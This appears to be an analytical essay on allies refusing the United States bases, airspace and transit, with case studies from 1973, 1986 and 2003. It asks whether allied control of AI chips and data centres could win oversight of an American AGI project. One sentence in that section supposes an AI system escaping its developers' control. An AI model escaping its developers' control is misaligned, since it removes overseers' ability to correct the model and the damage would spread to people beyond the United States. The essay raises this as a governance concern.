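# Allied refusal of bases, airspace, intelligence and chips as leverage over the United States

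## What allies can refuse, and what a refusal can achieve

The United States fights its wars far from home, largely from the territory of other countries. Its aircraft take off from runways in Qatar and Britain, its warships take on fuel and ammunition in foreign ports, and it has listening stations in Australia and Japan. All of this requires the host government's permission, which political scientists call access. Allies have usually given it but have sometimes refused, most recently during the American war against Iran in 2026.

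An ally that refuses Washington something it needs may gain leverage, meaning the ability to change what another state decides. Scholars of alliances have long asked how much leverage a refusal brings. The question now also matters for artificial intelligence, because some of the same allies supply chips and host data centres for American AI. Some writers hope these allies could withhold those too, until Washington accepts outside oversight of its most powerful AI systems.

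### Why distance makes hosts necessary

*Iran and the Hidden Cost of Wartime Access* (2026), by the political scientist Rachel Metz, describes two obstacles for any state that wants to fight on another continent, range and supply. Guns cannot fire across oceans, fighter aircraft cannot fly far without refuelling, and their pilots need rest. The tanker aircraft that refuel them also need runways. A large force quickly uses up fuel and ammunition, and it needs spare parts, food, water and hospitals. The longer the route from depot to front, the more ships, aircraft and lorries it takes to deliver the same tonnage, because each vehicle spends more of its time travelling. Even rich militaries run short of transport quickly, because they prefer to spend their money on combat systems.

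Aircraft carriers can only partly make up for a refusal of bases, because they sail in international waters but still rely on foreign ports. During the Iran war, two American carriers operated in the Arabian Sea, but the ships that resupplied them loaded in other countries' ports. When a fire disabled one of the carriers, the *Gerald Ford*, it left the region and went to an American naval installation on Crete for repairs.

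Intelligence work also depends on location. Radio signals weaken as they travel, so an antenna has to be fairly near its target, and reconnaissance aircraft need somewhere to land. From the mid-1950s the United States ran a string of stations on Turkey's Black Sea coast because they were close enough to pick up signals from Soviet missile tests. It built early-warning sites in Greenland because the shortest route for a Soviet attack ran over the North Pole. Satellites and computer intrusion have reduced this dependence on geography but not ended it. A large installation at Pine Gap, in the middle of Australia, has for decades supported the satellites that detect missile launches.

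In *U.S. Overseas Basing*, a study for Congress, Nicastro and Tilghman (2024) counted at least 128 American bases in at least 51 countries. They classed 68 as persistent, meaning that American forces have used them continuously for 15 years or more and have some control over them. Fifty-six of the persistent bases date from the Cold War.

*Allies and Access* (Carson, Metz and Poast, 2025) argues that access to bases and airspace is the most neglected benefit the United States draws from its alliances. Debates about whether allies contribute enough usually focus on defence budgets and troop numbers. In the 1991 Gulf War, partners flew less than 15 per cent of the coalition's sorties against Iraqi forces, but most of the American airpower depended on their runways, ports and airspace. In the 1999 Kosovo campaign, American aircraft flew most of the nearly 40,000 sorties, almost all of them from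 partners' bases. The paper concludes that without hosts, the United States would have had to rely on carriers and long-range weapons, and would probably not have fought many of its post-war campaigns. That last claim is a counterfactual inferred from logistics, not from any case in which every host refused.

An older essay in *Foreign Affairs* disputes how deep this dependence is. It points out that the United States has managed to add new operating sites for every major conflict in 40 years, and argues that better technology now lets it send forces from home for anything short of a massive mobilisation. The claim about technology contradicts Carson and colleagues. The record of new sites does not, because the United States still needed hosts for each war, but it does suggest that one host can replace another. The United States needs a runway near the fighting but may not need any particular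 government's, which is discouraging for an ally thinking of refusing.

### What a government can grant or withhold

The kinds of access a host can grant differ mainly in how far they involve it in the fighting. Overflight is passage through a country's airspace without landing. Transit is the movement of troops or cargo across its land or through its waters, as when Egypt let American carriers through the Suez Canal in 1991. Logistical access covers refuelling, loading, storage and repair. Permission for combat sorties involves the host most, because attacks then start from its own soil, which gives the enemy an obvious reason to hit back there. Intelligence sites are somewhat different because they operate in peace as well as war, and a host may have one without any military base.

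A government can combine these as it likes. Metz lists some of the usual restrictions: allowing support flights but not combat missions, allowing defensive but not offensive operations, or allowing only the use of airspace. A refusal is therefore often partial, and an ally can truthfully tell its voters that it has stayed out of a war while American transport aircraft refuel on its territory.

The more important division is between peacetime access, a standing permission to station forces or run facilities, and wartime access, permission for one particular operation. Governments decide the two separately. The United States had few basing arrangements with Afghanistan's neighbours after the attacks of September 2001, but Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan soon let it fight from or through their territory. A government may also host American forces for decades and then refuse them wartime access. Metz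 observes that peacetime hosts often allow wartime use. The *Foreign Affairs* essay quotes a 2016 study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which found that large permanent bases do not make wartime permission more likely. Both can be true if most governments grant wartime access whether or not they host a base.

Stanford FSI's *Military Access* (2026) summarises a talk in which Metz argued that allies say yes because they expect security in return. They expect American protection in general, and particularly against retaliation by the country under attack. They refuse, or attach heavy restrictions, when openly aligning with Washington would do them too much political harm at home.

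### Consent in law

Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, military aircraft may not fly over another state's territory or land there without its authorisation. Jenkins (2021), in *Above or Beyond*, a survey of overflight problems for American planners, stresses that the rule has no wartime exception. Territory includes the sea up to 12 nautical miles from the coast. There are exceptions for aircraft in distress, international straits, and sea lanes through archipelagic states such as Indonesia and the Philippines, where the coastal state may not suspend passage.

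No police force enforces the rule that military aircraft need permission to enter another country's airspace, and the United States has broken it when it wanted to badly enough. The best-known case is the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's house in Pakistan. In 2002, Austria gave permission for a single American tanker aircraft to cross its airspace, and two stealth aircraft flew hidden beneath the tanker. Austrian fighter pilots saw them. Within a year, Austria was refusing to let American troops in Germany use its railways and airspace to get to Iraq. Jenkins calls the hidden flight counterproductive, which seems fair, although Austria is a neutral state and might have refused anyway. He concludes more broadly that violating airspace is possible but always has harmful consequences for the violator.

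Agreements with each host country govern the use of bases. According to the *Foreign Affairs* essay, these typically oblige the United States to consult the host government before any operation out of the ordinary. Spain's agreement, the *Convenio entre el Reino de España y los Estados Unidos de América* (BOE, Spain's official gazette, 1989), covers the naval base at Rota and the air base at Morón. Article 2 allows American forces to use Spanish facilities, territory and airspace for purposes within the agreement's "bilateral or multilateral" scope. Any use beyond those purposes needs the Spanish government's prior authorisation.

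The consolidated text in the Ministerio de Defensa's *Convenio de cooperación para la defensa* (2013) confirms that amendments in 2002 and 2012 left that wording unchanged. Other articles add to Spain's powers. If either country comes under threat or attack while acting within the agreed purposes, the two governments must agree on when and how American forces use the facilities (Article 12). Nuclear weapons may not enter Spain without its government's consent (Article 11). A Spanish officer commands each base and receives a yearly account of the weapons in the American installations (Article 16). The United States must share intelligence of interest to Spain that it gathers at collection sites there, and Spanish personnel may work at those sites (Article 18).

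On paper this is a strong position, but Article 2 depends on the purpose of a flight, which is hard to verify. An aircraft may refuel at Rota without special permission on a routine journey, but not on its way to bomb Iran. In March 2026, after Madrid had ruled out use of the bases for the Iran war, an American transport aircraft landed at Rota and left for Sicily a few hours later, and the Spanish defence ministry would not clarify where such flights were going. In *What can the United States do at the Rota base?* (2026), published by the newspaper Ara, two Spanish analysts doubted that the ban could be enforced very strictly. Jordi Calvo said that Spain could not monitor every movement at the base, and that if necessary the Americans might choose not to inform Spain and the Spanish might choose not to ask. Pol Molas did not expect Spanish military police to intervene on the runway.

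A host with a deeper grievance can end the basing arrangement altogether, not just refuse one operation. Inkstick's *Are US military bases overseas crucial assets or risky liabilities* cites the Philippines, which evicted American forces in 1992.

### Three results of a refusal

Whether a refusal worked depends on its purpose, and discussions of the subject often conflate three results that differ greatly in value.

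The most modest effect of a refusal is higher cost or delay. The operation goes ahead, but by a longer route, from a worse base or at a later date. Jenkins estimates that if Indonesia closed its airspace to aircraft flying north from Australia, they would have to detour a thousand nautical miles over Papua New Guinea, assuming that Papua New Guinea agreed. When Pakistan closed the supply road from Karachi to Afghanistan in 2011, it greatly complicated the coalition's war there but did not end it. The effect of such refusals depends on the price and quality of the substitute, meaning the other route, host or method that achieves the same end.

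A refusal may also stop an operation. This is hard to establish, because it takes evidence that Washington intended to act and gave up because of the refusal, not for reasons of its own. A refusal may also stop only part of an operation. Turkey's refusal in 2003 kept the US Army from opening a northern front against Iraq, but the invasion went ahead from Kuwait.

The most a refusal can achieve is a lasting say over American policy. The ally gains a recognised right to see, question or block later American decisions, and Washington respects that right even when it is inconvenient. Spain's agreement contains something similar, a veto over nuclear weapons on Spanish soil that has outlasted many governments in both countries. But the veto gives Spain no say in where else the United States keeps such weapons, let alone in whether it goes to war. The law of access does not extend an ally's control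 over its territory to American policy more broadly.

Metz's article gives a reason to think that even this modest result could add up. A government considering war weighs its aims against the likely losses and expense. Generous access reduces both, which makes force the easy choice even when it is unlikely to serve any political purpose. The United States went to war with Iran, more than 6,000 miles away, in part "because it could". Metz suggests that if refusals became common, Washington might fight fewer unwise wars. She grants that the ability to fight far from home can also deter aggressors, so some of that deterrence would be lost too.

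The argument is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can observe the wars that a lack of access prevented. One detail of the Iran case supports it. Most Gulf states had said they did not want the war, but they granted access once it was under way. A government that can count on its allies to do this has little reason to weigh their objections beforehand. Even if Metz is right, allies who were known to refuse would make some American wars less likely but would not gain any right to take part in the decision.

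### AGI, chips and the case for oversight

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. American companies lead the effort to build it. One or more of those companies might keep control of an American AGI project, or the federal government might take it over or run it jointly with them.

Such a project needs compute, meaning the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run their models. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and serving it to users takes many more. This hardware needs land and electricity, and some of it is outside the United States. A data centre in another country that serves American companies is hosted compute, and it resembles a foreign base in that the local government could, in principle, close it.

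No country controls the AI chip supply chain alone. Nvidia and other American firms design most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures most of them. TSMC prints the finest circuit patterns with machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, knows how to build. South Korean firms supply much of the specialised memory. Stages like these, with few suppliers that can't be replaced quickly, are called chokepoints, and several of the most important are in countries that depend on American protection.

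Some writers on AI governance want allied governments to have a recognised right to see, question or block decisions about an American AGI project, partly because allies would also bear the consequences. If an AI system escaped its developers' control, the damage would spread beyond the United States. If it stayed under control, whoever commanded it might gain such a large military and economic lead that allies could no longer bargain with Washington about anything. Some also doubt that America's own checks would hold once AI could replace the officials and soldiers who might otherwise refuse an improper order. Critics usually reply that foreign oversight would slow the project and make its secrets more likely to leak, which would benefit China.

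Delaying the project does very little to give allies oversight of it. An ally that holds up a shipment of chips for three months learns nothing about what the next model can do, and if it closes a data centre, the work may move to Texas. Overseers would need regular information and a right to object that carried over from one model to the next. To win that right over decisions made in America, the allies would have to withhold things they control at home, and succeed before the project found substitutes.

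## The 1973 airlift and the 1986 Libya raid

Twice in the later Cold War, several European governments refused to help with an American operation, but it went ahead using bases in a country that agreed. In October 1973 the United States flew weapons to Israel through a Portuguese base in the Azores. In April 1986 it bombed Libya from airfields in England. American officials kept good records of both operations, which show roughly how much the refusals hindered them and how close they came to hindering them more.

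### Who refused in 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. The Soviet Union was soon flying arms to both, and on 12 October President Nixon ordered an American airlift to Israel, Operation Nickel Grass. Neither of the Air Force's two long-range transports, the C-141 and the much larger C-5, could carry a full load to Israel without refuelling on the way.

The obvious stops for the airlift were the European bases that American transports used every week. The General Accounting Office's *Airlift Operations Of The Military Airlift Command* (1975), an audit for Congress, reports that the United States could not get clearance to use those in Britain, Spain, Italy, Greece and Turkey. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's official history, *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, the allies feared an Arab oil embargo and closed their territory and airspace, which infuriated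 Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger.

The Air Force loaded some equipment in West Germany, so Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nickel Grass* (1998) slightly overstates the case when it calls Portugal the single exception. To respect the flight restrictions, the Air Force flew the cargo from West Germany west to the Azores, then back east through the Strait of Gibraltar and along the middle of the Mediterranean. When the Greek government objected to the route on 22 October, the Air Force moved it south of Crete.

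### How Washington obtained the Azores base

Portugal looked well placed to bargain over Lajes, its air base in the Azores. It was fighting to keep its African colonies, Congress was restricting arms exports to it, and the American lease on the base would expire in February 1974. In *Memorandum From the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, Pickering expected the Portuguese to ask "as high an economic and policy price as they can get" for renewing the lease.

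Washington first tried to use Lajes without asking Portugal's permission. In the State Department's *Telegram 202479 From the Department of State to the Embassy in Portugal* (1973), Kissinger told the embassy to inform the foreign minister, Rui Patrício, that 10 to 20 chartered aircraft a day would stop there, starting that night. He hoped the Portuguese would take the news "without further comment". In return, Patrício asked for surface-to-air missiles for Portuguese Guinea, where his government expected air attacks, and for general political support.

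Nixon replied on 13 October with a personal letter to the prime minister, Marcello Caetano, sent in the State Department's *Telegram 203571*. He wrote that he would not bargain and could not supply the missiles. If Arab states punished Portugal with terrorism or an oil boycott, the United States would consult it about what to do. If Portugal refused, he warned, Washington would have to "adopt measures which cannot but hurt our relationship" and would remember the refusal should Portugal later need help. The embassy was to add that Congress would end its remaining support for Portugal if it learned of the Portuguese attitude.

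Caetano gave way the same day and overruled his foreign minister. He replied, according to the State Department's *Telegram 203651*, that he did not wish to force Nixon into "violent measures" and that he relied on Nixon's word that Portugal would not remain defenceless. The Pentagon's historians record that the administration also promised to fight an amendment to the foreign aid bill that would have restricted exports useful in Portugal's colonial wars. It is not known whether the threat or this promise counted for more, but Caetano's reply mentioned the threat and not the amendment.

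Meanwhile, 18 loaded transports stood at Dover Air Force Base in Delaware, waiting for permission to land at Lajes. For those few hours Portugal was almost irreplaceable, and Nixon still refused it the missiles. In a *Letter From Portuguese Prime Minister Caetano to President Nixon*, which his ambassador delivered in November, Caetano complained bitterly that the United States had demanded Portugal's help while Congress was voting to deny it arms. Portugal had strong leverage over the airlift, but Nixon bargained over the wider relationship, where its leverage was weak.

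### What the airlift could have carried without Lajes

GAO calculated that a C-5 flying non-stop from the American east coast could have delivered 33 tons, compared with the average of 73 tons it delivered with a stop at Lajes. A C-141 could not have carried any cargo non-stop. Moving the 22,497 tons that the Air Force took to Israel non-stop would have required more than 670 C-5 flights and, at the Pentagon's set arrival rate, about 100 days instead of 33. It was also doubtful that the aircraft could have flown home without refuelling. GAO concluded that the airlift would have been impossible in practice without either Lajes or aerial refuelling.

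With Lajes available, by contrast, the five refusals reduced the tonnage delivered very little. The Air Force estimated that the base could handle 42 transports a day in each direction. For political reasons, Schlesinger never let more than 23 a day land in Israel, so a single host provided nearly twice the capacity the airlift used.

Israel would still have received American materiel if the military airlift had been impossible. Its own airliners carried 5,500 tons from the United States. The US Navy refuelled Skyhawk attack aircraft on their way to Israel, using carriers that included one off the Azores and another in the Mediterranean. Ships eventually brought about 74 per cent of American materiel, although the first did not arrive until 2 November, more than a week after the ceasefire agreement. A Portuguese refusal would mainly have delayed supplies. The military airlift delivered about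 8,800 tons before the ceasefire agreement, most of which would otherwise have arrived too late.

Sources disagree about how much the airlift affected the war. Air & Space Forces Magazine treats it as a key to Israel's victory, because Israeli forces no longer had to save ammunition and could attack. The Pentagon's historians think that Israel's ambassador exaggerated the ammunition shortage to hurry Kissinger. GAO judged that too few tanks and heavy guns came by air to affect the outcome. Portugal could very probably have stopped the airlift, but it is much less clear that stopping it would have changed the war.

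### The request for help against Libya

On 5 April 1986 a bomb wrecked a West Berlin nightclub popular with American servicemen. Intercepted messages tied Libya to the attack, and on 9 April President Reagan authorised an air strike, Operation El Dorado Canyon. *Raid on Libya*, Endicott's official Air Force history, describes how Vernon Walters, the American ambassador to the United Nations, pressed five European governments for tougher sanctions on Libya. He also discussed support for a raid with three of them, the British, French and Spanish. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *El Dorado Canyon* (1999) adds West Germany and Italy to the countries that refused to cooperate, but by Endicott's account Walters did not discuss the raid with either.

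Spain's refusal came in response to a rather vague question. The prime minister, Felipe González, told reporters that Walters had "indirectly" asked about flying over Spain and using Spanish bases, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Allies Condemn Raid; Britain, Israel Voice Support*. According to a chronology from the CEPC (2021), a Spanish state research centre, González recalled that Walters sounded him out on what Spain's position would be if Washington decided to attack. Asking in this way lets a host decline without rejecting a formal request.

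González publicly disagreed with the raid, implying that it would bring more terrorism. Three weeks later, the CIA's *Prospects for West European Assistance in Further US Military Moves* (1986), a secret memorandum for the White House, examined the less public reasons. According to the memorandum, Spain had some of the strongest reservations in Western Europe about alienating the Arab world. González probably also worried about Spain's enclaves on the Moroccan coast. He had an election in June, and talks on the future of the American bases were about to start.

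France said publicly that the attack "restarts the chain of violence". The CIA attributed the refusal to older worries about French hostages in Lebanon, French citizens in Libya and trade with Arab countries, and to a traditional reluctance to join anything France did not control. It is uncertain who made the decision. François Mitterrand, the Socialist president, was sharing power with a conservative prime minister, Jacques Chirac, and the CIA believed that both men had to agree. The Los Angeles Times' *On Libya, the French May Indeed Be Misunderstood* reported that, according to most sources, Mitterrand hardly consulted Chirac. French officials hinted afterwards that they would have backed a serious attempt to overthrow the Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi. The CIA acknowledged that they might be saying this to deflect American pressure, assuming that Washington would not take them up on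 it.

Margaret Thatcher agreed to let the United States use its bases in Britain for the raid, after press reports that she had at first baulked. She told Parliament that, under long-standing arrangements, any emergency use of the bases was a joint decision (Hansard, 1986). In a letter a week after the raid, Thatcher (1986) wrote that she had agreed to strikes in self-defence on particular targets demonstrably involved in carrying out or supporting terrorism. Another raid from Britain would need a new American request. In some polls, nearly 70 per cent of Britons disagreed with her decision.

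Her terms gave Britain some say over what American aircraft could attack from British soil. They did not bind the aircraft on American carriers.

### The flight around Iberia

The Air Force flew its part of the raid with F-111 bombers based at Lakenheath in eastern England. Because France and Spain had closed their airspace to them, the bombers flew south past Portugal, turned east through the Strait of Gibraltar and followed the Mediterranean to Tripoli.

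Published distances for this flight vary. The Los Angeles Times gave 3,200 miles for the outward journey, which matches the 6,400-mile round trip in Air & Space Forces Magazine. Endicott puts the round trip at almost 6,000 miles, and the U.S. Air Force fact sheet *1986* gives 3,500 miles each way. Some of the variation may come from mixing nautical miles with ordinary ones, which are about 13 per cent shorter. These figures all cover the whole flight. For the detour alone, Fandom's *Bombing of Libya (1986)*, a page on a user-written wiki, gives an extra 1,300 miles each way, but this is the least reliable figure.

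The mission lasted about 13 hours, compared with about two for a standard F-111 sortie. Each bomber needed 8 to 12 refuellings, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Air Force had to bring in extra tankers from far-off bases in the last two days before the raid, and some of their crews learned what the mission was only on arrival. One F-111 pilot, describing the flight in Smithsonian magazine's *Above & Beyond*, said his longest previous mission had been four and a half hours. He refuelled ten times on the way to the target, though he had never before refuelled in radio silence or from a KC-10, the newer and larger of the two tanker types.

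The bombing went less well than the Air Force had hoped. Of the 18 F-111s that flew on to attack, one crashed into the sea, killing its crew of two, six did not bomb, and eleven did. The Air Force counted four of those eleven as successful and seven as misses. One crew bombed the neighbourhood of the French embassy. Endicott judges the raid more favourably because reconnaissance flights found severe damage at every target.

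The detour around France and Spain probably made the raid less accurate, but nobody has shown by how much. Endicott gives three reasons for the high number of aborted attacks: strict rules of engagement, the extreme length of the mission, and F-111 equipment known to be fragile. The rules required a crew to abandon its attack if any critical system failed, even seconds before release, and the long flight gave those systems more time to fail. One crew flew the wrong way after the last refuelling, possibly because of fatigue. But the Smithsonian pilot blames many of the misses on a planning error that gave every crew wrong coordinates for a navigation check. The wing's commander had also warned that too many bombers were being sent to Gaddafi's headquarters.

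The United States sent 18 F-111s on the 1986 Libya raid even though France kept its airspace closed. A pilot told the Defense Media Network that the original plan was to send 18 if France opened its airspace and six if it did not.

### If Britain had refused too

The United States already had two aircraft carriers off Libya, the *America* and the *Coral Sea*, and needed nobody's permission to launch from them. It involved Britain because of the number of targets. The planners had chosen five, three around Tripoli and two at Benghazi, and wanted to hit them all at once. Air Force officers involved in the planning said that two carriers did not have enough strike aircraft for this and that at least one more, perhaps two, would be needed. Waiting for more carriers would have given away any remaining surprise. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, accepted the argument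 and recommended using both the Navy and the Air Force.

John Lehman, the Navy secretary at the time, later wrote that the two carriers could have carried out the whole raid. John Admire, a Marine general who had helped plan operations in Europe, agreed, and both men said the Air Force was included to placate it. Each side was defending its own service. But Crowe was an admiral, so his support for the F-111s is the best evidence that the planners' doubts were genuine.

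The bombers at Lakenheath and most of their refuelling, which came from tankers at Mildenhall and Fairford, depended on British permission. If Britain had refused, the United States would still have had its carriers, with the 14 A-6 bombers that they sent to Benghazi. Reagan could then have attacked fewer targets or waited for another carrier. Leaks to the press had already made surprise almost impossible, which weakened the case against waiting.

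Without British bases, the United States would most likely have launched a smaller or later raid using the Navy alone, and it might not have hit Tripoli. Leaving out Tripoli might have mattered politically. Air & Space Forces Magazine argues that the strikes near Gaddafi's own quarters shook him in a way that an attack on Benghazi alone never would have. Thatcher and her ministers quoted Pentagon sources to persuade the public that the British bases had been essential. The CIA warned that if Washington staged another successful attack without them, the opposition would claim that the Americans had duped her. Its analysts evidently thought such an attack possible.

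### Why one consent outweighed several refusals

How much the refusals hurt the United States depended on its best remaining alternative. In 1973 it could fly through Lajes, in the Portuguese Azores, and that route delivered everything Schlesinger was willing to send. In 1986 its bombers could fly from Britain around France, a 13-hour flight that needed many tankers and was worse than crossing France, but good enough. Another refusal would have mattered only if it had come from Portugal in 1973 or Britain in 1986.

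The effects of refusals are hard to add together because each depends on what other governments do. Spain's refusal mattered in 1986 only because France had also refused. If France had opened its airspace, the bombers would have had no reason to fly near Spain. In 1973, five governments refused the use of their bases, but a sixth allowed it, and that was enough for the airlift to go ahead.

When some allies refuse, the remaining host also becomes more valuable, and Washington concentrates on it. In 1973 Washington threatened Portugal. Britain was in a better position in 1986, and the CIA believed that Thatcher expected something in return for her support. Her party chairman was already calling for the Senate to approve an extradition treaty and for British trade to be exempt from American laws that applied outside the United States. By refusing, France and Spain had in effect improved Britain's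 bargaining position rather than their own.

The recorded motives for refusing were fear of an oil embargo, terrorism and lost trade. A government with those worries wants to be seen to stay out, and it can do that whether or not the aircraft fly, so it would be unfair to call the refusals failures just because the operations went ahead. But an ally that wants to stop an operation first has to find out which other government could host it and persuade that government to refuse too.

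### What changed afterwards

The 1973 refusals changed American policy in ways that made future refusals less effective. Schlesinger had wanted the C-5s to fly straight to Israel, refuelling in the air, but found that the Air Force had too few crews trained to do it. Portugal's leverage over the airlift therefore depended partly on this shortage of trained crews. GAO urged the Pentagon to train more, and advised planners not to count on any air base outside territory under American control. The Air Force made aerial refuelling a requirement for its transports, so that they could operate without forward bases if necessary. By the time of a follow-up letter from GAO (1978), about 80 per cent of C-5 crews had qualified in aerial refuelling.

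Washington still wanted to keep the Lajes base, while depending on it less. Kissinger (1973), in *National Security Study Memorandum 189*, ordered a priority review of the negotiations over the base, to be ready by early December.

The Air Force drew a similar lesson from 1986. It began fixing the faults the raid had exposed in the F-111, and five years later those bombers destroyed more targets in the Gulf War than any other aircraft. It also took the raid as proof that fighters with enough land-based tankers could strike precisely at very long range. Nothing in Endicott's history or the CIA memorandum suggests that anyone in Washington concluded the United States should consult France or Spain sooner.

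If anything, the allies moved towards the American position. By early May European governments had cut the number of Libyan diplomats and restricted the rest. At a summit in Tokyo, the leaders of the large Western economies named Libya as a sponsor of terrorism. The CIA read these steps as an effort to prevent further American attacks by cooperating on other measures. It also found European leaders worried that American resentment might weaken support for NATO.

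The same analysts thought France might still join a campaign against Gaddafi, but probably only if the two governments first agreed on a broad strategy and French forces attacked from Chad. Those terms would have given France a real part in deciding US policy toward Libya. The United States did not need to accept them as long as its bombers could take off from England.

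## Turkey's refusal of troop transit in 2003

France and Spain kept American bombers out of their airspace in 1986. The United States asked Turkey for much more in 2003, when it sought permission to send an army through the country to invade Iraq. The administration of George W. Bush wanted to attack from Kuwait in the south and Turkey in the north at the same time. The Turkish government agreed, but the plan fell three votes short in parliament.

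### The northern front and its price

The main force in the north was to be the 4th Infantry Division, an armoured unit that Knights (2003), in *Basing Restrictions Shape Concept and Conduct of War*, called arguably the most modern in the American military. Attacks from both sides would have forced Saddam Hussein to divide his army, which would probably have shortened the war.

Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, raised the idea in Ankara in July 2002 and returned in December, days after a new government took office. According to *A Government Devoid of Strong Leadership* (Yılmaz, 2021), he proposed that American officers first inspect Turkish bases, then improve them, and then station troops there for the war.

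The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq*, a May 2003 report to Congress, gives the most detailed account of the bargaining that followed. In the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft had attacked Iraq from Turkish bases, but the United States had not tried to bring in an army. This time it reportedly asked to deploy more than 80,000 troops. Turkey offered to take 15,000, and they settled on 62,000 troops, 255 warplanes and 65 helicopters for six months.

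Turkey feared that a war would create an independent Kurdish state in northern Iraq and revive the insurgency of the PKK, a Kurdish guerrilla group, at home. That conflict had killed 30,000 people between 1984 and 1999. Turkey's other main worry was economic. The country was recovering from its worst recession in 50 years, and Turks believed that closing the border with Iraq before the 1991 war had cost them at least $30 billion, for which nobody had compensated them.

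In the draft agreement, the United States offered Turkey $2 billion in military aid and $4 billion in economic aid, and Turkey could use the economic aid to back $24 billion in cheaper loans. Turkey could also have sent perhaps 40,000 troops into a buffer zone reaching about 12 miles into Iraq. Washington reportedly promised it a place at the final negotiations over a post-war Iraqi government. Consenting to the troop transit would have given Turkey a larger say over American policy than Britain got in 1986.

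On 6 February parliament let about 3,500 American personnel into the country to upgrade ports and air bases. By the end of the month, ships carrying the division's equipment were waiting off the Turkish coast.

### Why the motion failed

The governing Justice and Development Party (AKP) held 363 of the 550 seats. On 1 March, in a closed session, 264 deputies voted for the motion, 250 voted against and 19 abstained. Some deputies told reporters that it had passed. Forty minutes later, as RFE/RL (2003) reported, the speaker ruled that it had not, because the constitution required a majority of the 533 deputies present, or 267 votes. The abstaining deputies counted as present, which left the motion three votes short.

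Drawing on interviews with ministers of the time, Taydaş and Özdamar count 97 AKP deputies who did not support the motion in *A Divided Government, an Ideological Parliament, and an Insecure Leader*, and say it failed mainly because no one was clearly in charge. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan led the party but had no seat in parliament, because a political ban over a 1997 speech had kept him out of the November 2002 general election. Parliament lifted the ban in December, but he could not stand until a by-election on 9 March. Abdullah Gül was prime minister in the meantime. Both men backed the motion, Gül with great reluctance. According to Yılmaz, Erdoğan risked splitting the party if he forced its deputies to vote for the motion.

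The leaders therefore allowed a free vote. At a party meeting beforehand, about 30 deputies had said they would vote against the motion and 15 that they would abstain, which would still have left a comfortable majority. More than twice as many defected, including three ministers, although the cabinet had unanimously sent the motion to parliament.

The deputies' constituents overwhelmingly opposed the war. In a 2002 survey by the Pew Research Center, 83 per cent of Turks opposed letting the United States use Turkish bases against Iraq. Meixler (2003) reported for the Associated Press that by the day of the vote, polls showed as many as 94 per cent against a war, and 50,000 people were demonstrating near parliament. Turkish newspapers described American negotiators as bullies. They also reported on the waiting ships, which made it look as if Washington had taken Turkey's consent for granted.

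President Ahmet Necdet Sezer, a former chief judge of the constitutional court, also objected on legal grounds. He argued that the constitution allowed foreign troops into Turkey only with "international legitimacy", which in his view required a new United Nations resolution authorising force against Iraq.

The Turkish military had great influence over security policy, so its support might still have saved the motion. Gül postponed the vote until after a meeting of the National Security Council, where ministers sat with the top commanders, hoping it would endorse the deployment. The council made no recommendation. Taydaş and Özdamar give three possible reasons. The new chief of staff, Hilmi Özkök, believed that soldiers should keep out of politics. The commanders disagreed about whether the war would help them against the PKK. And some AKP leaders suspected that secularist officers wanted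 their party, which had Islamist roots, to take all the blame for an unpopular war. A few days after the vote, Özkök said he had agreed with the motion, and some deputies announced that they would change sides. Since the motion had failed by only three votes, his silence beforehand probably caused its defeat.

Some scholars have interpreted the refusal as deliberate "soft balancing", in which a weaker state resists a stronger one by diplomatic rather than military means. Yılmaz is sceptical, because the government went back to parliament on 20 March with a new motion to help the Americans. The refusal also surprised both capitals, which suggests it was an accident. The State Department had reportedly already written a statement thanking Turkey for its approval.

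Yılmaz also cites the passage of the second motion, after Erdoğan had become prime minister, as evidence of how much strong leadership mattered. That is less convincing, because the second motion authorized much less and the war had already begun.

### How the invasion went ahead

Bush and his vice president, Dick Cheney, urged Gül and Erdoğan to reconsider, but the AKP leaders decided not to resubmit the motion. About 36 ships then took the 4th Infantry Division's equipment to Kuwait. The war began without the division. It reached Kuwait in early April, and it reached Saddam's home town, Tikrit, in mid-April, after Baghdad had fallen.

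The United States now wanted only permission to fly over Turkey. Even France and Germany, which strongly opposed the war, had granted overflight rights. The Turkish parliament approved overflights on 20 March by 332 votes to 202, with one abstention. Erdoğan had ruled out any use of Turkish bases, even for refuelling, according to a second report by RFE/RL (2003). His government then kept the airspace closed for another day while it asked for details of the flights and tried to link them to American acceptance of Turkish troops in northern Iraq. The United States refused the link, and Turkey opened its airspace unconditionally on 21 March.

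Turkey's permission to use its airspace helped the United States replace the northern front. In late March, up to 1,000 paratroopers, a small fraction of the planned force, flew across Turkey and jumped into Kurdish-held territory in northern Iraq. MERIP's *Turkey's Dangerous Game* (2003) explains the drop as a move to prevent a Turkish incursion. If so, the United States used Turkish airspace to help keep the Turkish army out of Iraq.

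The other substitute, the Iraqi Kurdish militias, was worse for Turkey. Michael Rubin argues in the Middle East Forum's *A comedy of errors* that American forces had little choice but to work more closely with them once Turkey had ruled itself out as a military partner. On 10 April Kurdish fighters entered Kirkuk, an oil city that Turkey had been determined to keep them from controlling. Under the draft agreement, tens of thousands of Turkish soldiers could have been in northern Iraq by then. Instead, Turkey had to settle for sending a few military observers.

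The Christian Science Monitor's *US gets overfly rights, but fears Turk invasion in N. Iraq* (2003) reported that Washington withdrew the $6 billion it had offered Turkey for troop transit. The money was payment for a service that Turkey had not provided, so withdrawing it was hardly a reprisal. Congress soon approved $1 billion, enough to back $8.5 billion in loans, and the House of Representatives defeated an attempt to remove it. Turkey would lose this new money if it sent troops into northern Iraq on its own, unless the secretary of state made an exception.

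Yaşar Yakış, the foreign minister during the talks, later admitted that his government had made a "very serious strategic mistake". It had believed that the United States could not open a northern front without Turkey, and that long negotiations would therefore win Turkey better terms, but the Americans were working on other plans in the meantime.

### The dispute over the insurgency

Few people doubt that the refusal made the invasion harder. Saddam no longer had to worry about a northern front, so he could move infantry and Republican Guard units south to defend Baghdad. On 27 March Wolfowitz told a House committee that the end of the war would be closer if the United States had an armoured force in the north. According to the Middle East Forum article, many American officers privately blamed the vote for the deaths of their soldiers.

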